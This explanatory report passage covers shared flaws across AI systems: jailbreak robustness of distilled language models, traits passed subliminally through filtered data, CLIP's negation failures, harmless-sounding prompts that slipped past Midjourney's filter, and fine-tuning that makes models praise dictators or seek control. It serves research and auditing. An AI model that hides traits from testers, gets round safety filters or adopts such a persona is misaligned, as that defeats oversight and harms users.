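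The estimate can therefore be too high but not too low. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that if the search always found the input that breaks the most remaining models, its count for a group of eight would be at most 1 + ln 8 (about 3.1) times the true minimum. They have no such limit for the error from inputs that the search misses, so a different search method may give a different count for the same group.

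### Twenty digit classifiers and one teacher

The researchers first tried the measure on programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built three groups of 20 classifiers. In the most uniform group, the classifiers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. In the middle group, the training data and method also varied, and the most varied group included several network designs. The researchers then altered test images very slightly and counted a classifier as broken if its answer changed.

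The most varied group needed the largest number of distinct inputs, especially when the alterations had to be very small. It was also the most accurate group, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the most uniform one, so some of its advantage may come from better classifiers rather than variety.

The second digit experiment avoids this problem because it follows the same classifiers over time. The researchers trained the 20 varied classifiers further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. Afterwards, substantially fewer distinct inputs were enough to break 85% of the group. The classifiers had become more alike in how they could be broken, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

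The twenty classifiers also trained on the same new images, so either the teacher's labels or the shared images could have caused the change. The images are a plausible cause, given what Bommasani and colleagues found about shared data.

### Language models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, is a common way to improve language models, and many open models have learned from a few leading ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared two groups of open models before and after distillation. Both groups learned first from outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then from outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus (the paper gives the version as both 4.5 and 4.6). The researchers counted a model as broken if an automatic judge classified its answer to a harmful request as harmful.

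The numbers below are averages over 100 harmful requests. The figures for half a group come from multiplying the published values by the group's size.

| Target | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude Opus's outputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 5.41 inputs | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

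Which teacher did more harm depended on the group of models. DeepSeek-R1's outputs accounted for most of the fall in the group of eight models from five developers. Claude's outputs did most of the damage in the group of six, which had five Qwen models and one Llama model. Even before the training, an attacker needed little more than one input to break half of the six, so the number of inputs needed could hardly fall further.

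In a third group, of ten small models, the researchers also tracked each model's individual robustness. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness (for an 85% share of the group) fell by 15.0%. Systemic robustness also began to fall earlier in training.

Growing overlap between the models' weaknesses may not explain the whole 15.0% drop, because the number of inputs also falls when models become weaker. Suppose eight models fail independently, and each altered request has a 40% chance of breaking any one of them. Someone who tries requests one after another, and keeps only those that break a model no earlier request broke, will keep about 4.0 on average by the time all eight are broken. If the chance rises to 50%, the average falls to about 3.4, a drop of 15%, although the models have no more in common than before.

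Training on another model's outputs can weaken individual models in this way. The researchers count a model as broken without any attack if it complies with the *unaltered* request, so a model that stops refusing would presumably lower the number by itself. The digit experiment is better evidence of growing overlap because the classifiers' individual robustness held steady. A tighter test with language models would compare a group in which each model trains on a different teacher's outputs with a group in which all models share one teacher.

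The starting models also differed. The group of six began as base models with no safety training, while the group of eight had already learned to follow instructions or to reason. Results for open and mostly small models may not carry over to large commercial ones with several layers of protection. Still, the researchers found the same downward trend when they changed the search method, which makes it less likely that gaps in one method's search produced the trend.

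### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A developer who distils a model may therefore fail to block unwanted traits by checking the training data.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction or the word "owl", but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

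The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, learning from the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's trait amounts to a small change Δ in those weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training measures the gap by squared error, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and the teacher's change tells us whether they point the same way:

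Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and moves partly towards it whenever the trait affects the outputs. This holds even if the outputs aren't about owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the two factors no longer match and the guarantee doesn't hold.

This argument applies to small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also treats the trait as a change in weights, whereas the teacher's preference for owls came from an instruction.

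### How much the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started independently, which suggested that a common starting point was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. The developers of each family had released several versions of the same model trained under different conditions, so Tang and colleagues could pair a teacher and a student that differed in only one respect.

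For each pairing, they trained many students on numbers generated by a teacher that loved a particular animal, and many controls on numbers from a model without that preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

| Difference between teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 86% |
| Training data (its order for Pythia, its content for OLMo) | 47% | 37% |
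| Starting weights | 16% | 48% |
| Both | 19% | 37% |

All these shares were well above chance, so a common starting point is not necessary. Even between the two families, 14% of students beat every control. But the effects were usually small. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by 0.8 points when they differed in both respects.

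The Pythia results fit the idea that the starting weights matter most, but the OLMo results don't. In OLMo, students with the same training data but different starting weights did slightly better than those with the same starting weights but different data. In both families, sharing the entire model made by far the most difference, and companies that fine-tune copies of one open model share it in this way.

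Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. For Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but for OLMo only 5% to 36% did. At least in the Pythia models, much of the hidden signal was a slight bias in which numbers came up, which a person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice.

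Ordinary text can carry a preference between unrelated models more easily than the number lists can. Feng and colleagues review experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed from one model family to another through written answers, even after filters had removed every reference to the preferred subject. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in these answers, which human readers and AI judges could often spot. The transfer is therefore less mysterious than the one through number lists, but it may matter more in practice because developers usually distil models on text.

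### A trait that one application shows and another hides

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular method that takes relatively little compute, a developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the team's experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

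Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, separately for each adapter size. The peak in the middle disappeared, and smaller adapters gave stronger effects throughout. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned.

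Full fine-tuning is not necessarily safe, despite the 3% figure. Feng and colleagues found that it needs far more data to produce the effect, and Tang and colleagues used it to produce the effect in a small Pythia model. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong. Adapters, with which the effect is strongest, are also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so many developers use them.

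Feng and colleagues found that hidden traits grew stronger when they limited how much a model could change, whether by using smaller adapters or by penalising large changes. They had expected these limits to suppress the traits. They hypothesise that the limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its numbers than learning the numbers in detail.

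The most awkward finding for anyone who tests applications separately is that a trait can appear under one instruction and not under another. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that said the model was ChatGPT. With that instruction in place, 97.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. This fell to 13.0% with no instruction, close to the original model's 8.9%, and to 0.9% with Qwen's default instruction. If two applications used the fine-tuned model with different instructions, one team might see the trait constantly while the other saw no sign of it.

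The type of question matters too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. A tester who asked only the direct question would have missed this.

Someone with access to a model's weights can detect hidden traits more reliably. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that compares a student model's weight changes with the directions that represent different words in the base model. The method ranked the word for the student's hidden trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all 30. A company that uses a model only through a provider's service can't use this method because it can't inspect the weights.

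These experiments mostly track favourite animals because a preference for cats is harmless and easy to count. Misreading negation in long documents is a failure of skill rather than a preference, so it may not transfer between models in the same way.

### From laboratory groups to products

Because the researchers chose what the systems had in common, these experiments can support claims about cause that a survey of finished products cannot. They also show why a single estimate of the effect would mean little. Sharing an image model lowered joint failure in one experiment, and changing the instructions reduced a trait's frequency from nearly every answer to almost none.

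How often shared components make deployed products fail together depends on what the components are and how developers adapted them. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues noted that people had downloaded the language model BERT 24 million times in a month, and that 700 companies used the hiring platform HireVue. These figures give an idea of how many products could inherit a flaw, but they don't measure how many do.

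Outsiders often can't find out what products share, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that auditors could first measure how often the products fail together, which only requires submitting the same cases to each one. If they fail together unusually often, that could justify asking the companies to disclose which data and models they used.

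## Experiments that follow one flaw into different tasks

Products that often fail together may share something, but the pattern of failures doesn't identify the fault. Some researchers instead find a weakness in one component, then look for its effects in the systems built on it. Much of this work concerns CLIP, the image model from the experiment with earrings and necklaces.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It has two encoders, one for text and one for images. Researchers call the list of numbers that an encoder produces an embedding. Training adjusts the encoders until each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

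cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Developers reuse these encoders for different purposes. A search engine compares a query's embedding with those of stored pictures, and a text-to-image model generates a picture from the embedding of a description. A chatbot that accepts photographs passes the image encoder's output to a language model.

Suppose the text encoder E gives two different descriptions, x and y, exactly the same embedding. Any system G that a developer builds on E receives the same input for both, so G(E(x)) = G(E(y)). Even an otherwise perfect image generator could not draw the right picture for each. Real embeddings are usually only nearly equal, so G might still use the small difference, and only experiments can show whether it does.

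### Searching for texts that CLIP confuses

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, describe a program called MultiMon that looks for such confusions. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It keeps pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but that a second text model, DistilRoBERTa, encodes quite differently. If the two sentences really do mean different things, at least one of CLIP's encodings must be wrong. A collection of 616,767 picture captions produced more than two million such pairs.
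2. It gives the 150 pairs that CLIP finds most alike to a language model, such as GPT-4, and asks what kinds of mistake they have in common.
3. It asks a language model to write new pairs for each kind of mistake, then measures how many of them CLIP also confuses.
4. The researchers enter the new sentences into finished products and check the results.

GPT-4 named 14 patterns. The table shows seven of them, with the share of 82 new pairs whose CLIP similarity was above 0.88.

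| Pattern | Example pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The car is stopping" / "The car is not stopping" | 100% |
| Quantity words | "A bowl with many apples" / "A bowl with few apples" | 98.7% |
| Timing | "A child opening a birthday present" / "A child about to open a birthday present" | 96.2% |
| Who does what | "A man teaching a woman" / "A woman teaching a man" | 91.5% |
| Presence or absence | "A sky with clouds" / "A sky without clouds" | 91.5% |
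| Position | "A cat sitting on top of a car" / "A cat sitting underneath a car" | 89.6% |
| Number | "Two children playing soccer" / "Four children playing soccer" | 72.0% |

These rates describe the encoder, so the 100% for negation does not mean that every picture was wrong. The third step also checks the language model's explanations, which may sound plausible and still be wrong. One of GPT-4's explanations was that CLIP confuses words with two meanings, but only 1.2% of the new pairs for that pattern succeeded. GPT-4 named only two of the 14 patterns when it was given none of the confused pairs.

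### From the encoder to pictures, videos and 3D models

To test finished products, Tong and colleagues took 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a comparison version that started with random captions. They gave each pair to one of four image generators: Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which group each pair came from, and counted a pair as a failure if at least one picture didn't match its text. The failure rate was 80% for MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% for the comparison pairs.

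The researchers also found errors in systems that make videos and 3D models. Shap-E put eight chairs round a table instead of four. VideoFusion showed a spinning turbine when prompted for "a wind turbine at rest". A still picture of a turbine looks the same whether or not the turbine is turning, so a team testing an image generator could never see this confusion, even if the image generator used the same encoder as the video generator. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem and don't give failure rates for video or 3D.

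The flaw also affected safety. With less than ten minutes of work, the researchers found harmless-sounding requests that passed Midjourney's filter and produced gory pictures. They told the company before publishing.

Some of these failures also occur in image generators that don't rely on CLIP in the same way. Tong and colleagues took 27 inputs from the figures in their paper and tried them on DeepFloyd, which uses a text encoder called T5, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. About 70% of the inputs failed on each. These were showcase examples, so the rate for ordinary inputs could be much lower, but replacing the encoder doesn't guarantee that it will fix the problem. Tong and colleagues suspect the cause is gaps in the data that developers use to train encoders.

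Running MultiMon on T5 itself turned up some inputs that failed in the T5-based DeepFloyd but not in the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL, so at least some errors depend on the encoder.

### Photographs that CLIP cannot tell apart

Shengbang Tong then led *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a similar investigation of CLIP's *image* encoder. The researchers searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP encoded almost identically, with a similarity above 0.95, but that DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, encoded quite differently. For each pair, they wrote a simple question about a visible difference, such as which way a dog was facing.

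The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs. A chatbot scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so guessing gives about 25%. People got 95.7% of the individual questions right. Only two of the chatbots, GPT-4V and Gemini, did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

The low scores don't prove that the chatbots inherited CLIP's flaw, since the questions might be hard for other reasons. The researchers sorted the questions into nine patterns, such as counting and orientation, and compared each chatbot's results with CLIP's. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP's image encoder, the correlation was above 0.7. But a correlation across only nine patterns can change easily, especially when CLIP's score on each pattern comes from only 15 pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) notes that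 a single pair moves such a score by 6.67 percentage points and warns against interpreting the patterns individually.

An experiment that changed the encoder gives better evidence. The researchers trained the original LLaVA chatbot the same way with two different visual inputs. It scored 5.5% on MMVP with CLIP alone and 16.7% with CLIP and DINOv2 together. The combined version also gave the language model more visual data, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because using higher-resolution images provided even more data and raised the score only to 6.0%. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, adding DINOv2 raised the score less, from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150.

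An attacker can also exploit a shared encoder. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used only CLIP's public image encoders to compute image changes too faint for a person to notice. The altered images badly affected more than 20 models across four tasks: labelling the regions of a picture, finding objects, writing captions and answering questions. Such changes often transfer poorly between models with such different designs, and Hu and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to the models' shared reliance on CLIP.

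### Why a better encoder does not repair the products

If CLIP's owners released a version without these weaknesses, the products that use CLIP would not improve automatically. An image generator was trained on the old version's embeddings, and a repaired encoder would produce different ones. Tong and colleagues point out that developers would have to retrain most of the systems built on CLIP. They recommend more rigorous testing before release for any component that many developers are likely to reuse.

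*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports a direct test with LLaVA-1.5, which initially scored 23.33% on MMVP. Replacing CLIP's image encoder with an improved version, designed to remain compatible with the rest of the system, raised the score to 24.67%, which is two more pairs out of 150. The score reached 34.00% when the researchers also retuned the language model. We can't credit all of that rise to the new encoder, because they didn't test a retuned language model with the old encoder.

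This limits an advantage of sharing described earlier, that a provider's fix can reach every customer. The fix reaches customers who send their requests to a model on the provider's computers, but a company that copied an encoder and trained its own product around it has to repeat the repair.

A weakness in the encoder also doesn't always affect the product built on it. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) argues that CLIP can do badly at matching pictures with texts even when its embeddings contain the necessary details. Matching only compares two embeddings in a simple way, whereas a chatbot's language model can learn to extract more from the same embeddings.

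### A missing "no" in search, captions and X-rays

Researchers have measured negation failures that resemble the hypothetical lost "not". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. Its two tasks are to find pictures that match a query such as "a beach with no people" and to choose the right description of a picture from four options.

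The flaw looks mild in the search task. CLIP ranked the right photograph among its first five results for 54.8% of ordinary queries and 48.0% of queries with a negation added. The rest of the query still describes the photograph, so CLIP often finds it even if the "no" has little effect.

The same weakness looks far worse in the multiple-choice task. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer described something present, but only 3% of the time when it described something absent. Guessing would give 25%. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, the right answer is "there is no cat", and one wrong answer is "there is no dog". If the "no" has almost no effect on the embedding, the wrong answer matches the photograph much better because it mentions a dog, so the model can do much worse than guessing.

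Two models for medical images also had the problem. When a question about chest X-rays included a negation, BioMedCLIP's accuracy fell by 15.8% and CONCH's by 33.2%. A search company, a captioning service and a hospital could therefore all test how their models handle negation and disagree about whether the flaw is serious.

The training data probably explain much of the weakness. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. A batch of training examples rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so CLIP can do well in training by matching the nouns and ignoring the "not".

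### What the 2025 and 2026 retests found

CLIP still struggles with negation after several attempts to fix it, though later work changes our understanding of what is wrong. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found that the usual search tests are flawed because they accept only one photograph as correct, even though many can match a description such as "a kitchen with no people". They instead had a newer model, Qwen3-VL, judge whether each result matched the scene and whether it contained the unwanted object.

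CLIP's first result matched the scene and left out the unwanted object for 40.3% of NegBench queries. Three versions that other researchers had trained to handle negation or word order scored 41.6%, 43.8% and 53.1%. The best of these, NegCLIP, seems to have improved mainly at finding the right scene. We calculate from the published figures that, among the results that matched the scene, about 85% of CLIP's and about 86% of NegCLIP's left out the unwanted object.

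Sammani and colleagues also looked inside the text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones using the encoder's internal numbers. The classifier was at least 99% accurate at one of the middle layers, so the word "not" clearly affects those numbers, though this doesn't mean the encoder represents what the "not" applies to. When the researchers shifted the numbers in the direction the classifier had found, the share of simple queries with a correct first result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, without retraining CLIP. A product's developer needs access to the encoder's internals to do this.

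Researchers still disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that training on more examples of negation won't be enough, because part of the problem is how these models compare images with text. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures and found that they had serious difficulty with negation, but also that performance fell as models got larger and then rose again. In NegBench, larger CLIP models did not show this later improvement.

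A repair may also work for some users and not others. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested negation in seven languages. A correction called SpaceVLM helped substantially in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog, but its effect varied across languages with different grammar and scripts. A company that checked the repair only in English could easily overestimate how well it works. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) extends the tests to chatbots that interpret satellite images, another product whose developers might not think to look at research on ordinary photographs.

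None of these experiments measures how often the leading commercial products of late 2026 misread "not". The earlier work found failures in Midjourney 5.1 and GPT-4V, which are several generations old.

### Insecure code and answers about dictators

A flaw that a language model learns in one task can affect its behavior in unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

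*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the requests had not asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues compared this model with two controls. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on code with the same security holes, but the requests explained that the code was for a computer security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither control showed the same effect. The second control is more informative because its code was nearly identical and only the apparent purpose differed. The result suggests that the model had learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

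A test of a coding assistant would probably miss this, because such tests check whether programs run and perhaps whether they are secure. A security scan might well catch the bad code, but the team would then record a coding fault and look for a coding solution. To find the other symptoms, they would have to ask the assistant about politics or personal problems, which they have no reason to do when testing a coding product. Reviewing the training code would not help much either, since the same code had a different effect when the requests mentioned a course.

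*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews work that found the effect across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, including the smallest possible LoRA adapters. The symptoms depend on the training. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

### Did fine-tuning create the problem or release it?

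One explanation is that the model already contained something like a villainous character before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model's answers misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening one pattern in a model that had behaved well could raise its share of misaligned answers to 62%, and adjusting one in a misaligned model could return that model almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text associated with the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

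*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether a suspected persona component in the model's internal activity causes misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%, but the rate was zero when the researchers removed the component throughout training. Adding the component to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

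*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. It compares three versions of one Qwen coding model to support this. This explanation can't easily account for why adding a component to an untouched model causes misalignment, because that model's safety training was intact. Both processes could still contribute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the question open, partly because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods.

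If the persona explanation is right, every copy of a model has the weakness from the start, though tests done before fine-tuning may not reveal it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found the same component behind misalignment from four unrelated kinds of training. Firms that fine-tune one model for unrelated purposes could then each bring out the same weakness. The experiments used deliberately harmful training examples, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

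### Whether adaptation removes an inherited flaw

These may be flaws of raw components that training for a real product would remove. In a fairly direct test of this for negation, Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on ordinary captions and on captions with negations, then repeated both NegBench tasks on everyday photographs.

| Further training | Right photograph in the first five, negated queries | Multiple choice |
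|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negations | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negations, plus multiple-choice practice | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Further training on ordinary captions improved the search results but made the multiple-choice results slightly worse. A team that tested only its search engine would conclude that the training had reduced the flaw, although most of the gain came from better search in general. Training on captions with negations improved the multiple-choice results, but the best version still got nearly half the questions wrong.

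Specialised training did not fix the flaw in medicine either, as the results for BioMedCLIP and CONCH showed. One attempted repair replaced the flaw with a new one. ConCLIP, trained specifically on negation, gives nearly the same embedding to all negated captions, whatever object they mention, so it can distinguish "no dog" from "dog" but not from "no cat".

The objection is partly right, because adaptation can reduce an inherited flaw. In the persona experiments, researchers reduced misalignment to zero, but they did so by targeting a weakness they had already identified. Ordinary training for another purpose, by contrast, left CLIP's trouble with negation largely in place.

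### Tracing needs a component to start from

These experiments can show how a weakness leads to its symptoms once someone knows which component to examine. Tong and colleagues could compare so many captions because CLIP's text encoder is public and quick to run, and they didn't have to generate a picture for each one. They then knew which sentences to try on products that looked unrelated.

DALL-E 3's encoder is proprietary, so the researchers could only enter sentences and judge the pictures. Most of their chosen sentences produced incorrect pictures, but they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the encoder, the training data or the part that draws the picture.

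## Comparisons of errors across models and commercial services

A company that depends on one model can buy from a second supplier, and a person can try another service when one fails them. Both remedies help only if the second model makes different errors. Researchers can check this without access to the models' internals by giving many models the same inputs and comparing the answers.

### Three commercial services on the same inputs

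*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Connor Toups and colleagues, compares commercial services for three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each task, it covers three services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The data come from an audit that sent eleven datasets to the services every year from 2020 to 2022. The services were all much narrower than today's general-purpose models, so the results are now of historical interest.

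The table shows four of the datasets. We get the third column by multiplying the three error rates together.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail, if independent | All three failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Sentiment (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

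The rate at which all three services failed together was often about half the error rate of the best service. In those cases, when the best service failed, there was roughly an even chance that the other two did too.

Improvements to a single service did little to help people whom all the services failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points. The new version corrected Amazon's errors on 78 texts that all three services had got wrong, but it also created 78 new cases in which all three were wrong. Across all the cases in which a service improved by at least half a percentage point, only about 10% of its corrections were on inputs that both other services got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

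Hard cases could explain many of these shared failures, since any developer would probably fix them last. Toups and colleagues looked for signs of difficulty in two ways. Ten people had labelled each image in one set of faces, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three services failed. But the services also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. The second test used 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. On lesions that two dermatologists both judged correctly, two AI models failed together about as often as would be expected if their errors were independent, but they did so more often than expected on lesions that both dermatologists got wrong.

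The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing software with people doesn't guarantee independence. On the darkest skin, the models' joint-failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected if they failed independently, and on the lightest it was 1.5 points below, but the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components were the cause, because the companies disclosed very little about how they built the services.

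### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts how often two models that are both wrong choose the *same* wrong answer. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another.

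In the larger group of models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the smaller group, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The chance rates differ because most questions in the first set had ten options, while those in the second had four.

A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,000 questions, and the models gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. A customer who bought both as a precaution would therefore have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

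The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 jobs, or 1,800 pairs in all. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand and compared how each model's ratings deviated from theirs. For two average models from different companies, the correlation between these deviations was about 0.65.

The next table shows which factors predicted more similar errors. We used the published coefficients to calculate the last row, which is for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

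| What the two models have in common | 349 models | 71 models | 20 models, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 in correlation, not significant |
| Same architecture (network design) | +7.6 points | No data | No data |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 in correlation |

Accuracy mattered far more than the company in the second group, and somewhat less in the first. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get models whose remaining errors are unusually alike. These models would still make fewer errors in total, since the figures only describe questions that both models got wrong.

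### Twenty firms and no interview

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, that share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If they had all used one model, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

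Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion. The remaining 20% is hard to judge because some of the résumés may have been a poor fit for the job, and any sensible firm would reject those.

When the researchers limited each firm to one hire, the ranking changed, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, when all firms used the same model. The firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company. The errors of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

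*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which uses records of real hiring algorithms, reports that 42 models from the company pymetrics each screened applicants for several employers. An applicant rejected by one employer was therefore automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. To get the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment coincided about as often as they would if the firms' decisions were independent, which suggests that the higher rate of shared rejections in the pymetrics data isn't just how hiring has always worked.

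These figures measure rejections, not unemployment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues, as Peng and Garg do, that when firms have a fixed number of places to fill, a shared algorithm may change who goes without work but not how many people do.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they share weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

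CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer the same ten four-option questions, and each gets eight right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on a given question with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both would be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and they would then choose the same wrong option a third of the time, which adds about 0.013. The probability that they agree by chance is therefore about 0.65.

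| Where the two models go wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same two questions, different wrong answers | 8 of 10 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 6 of 10 | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it gives the first two rows the same score of 1, while CAPA gives them different scores. This difference matters for finding shared flaws because two models that invent the same diagnosis have more in common than two that invent different ones.

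The full version of CAPA also uses each model's confidence. If one model gives option A a 70% probability and option B 30%, and the other gives each 50%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.5.

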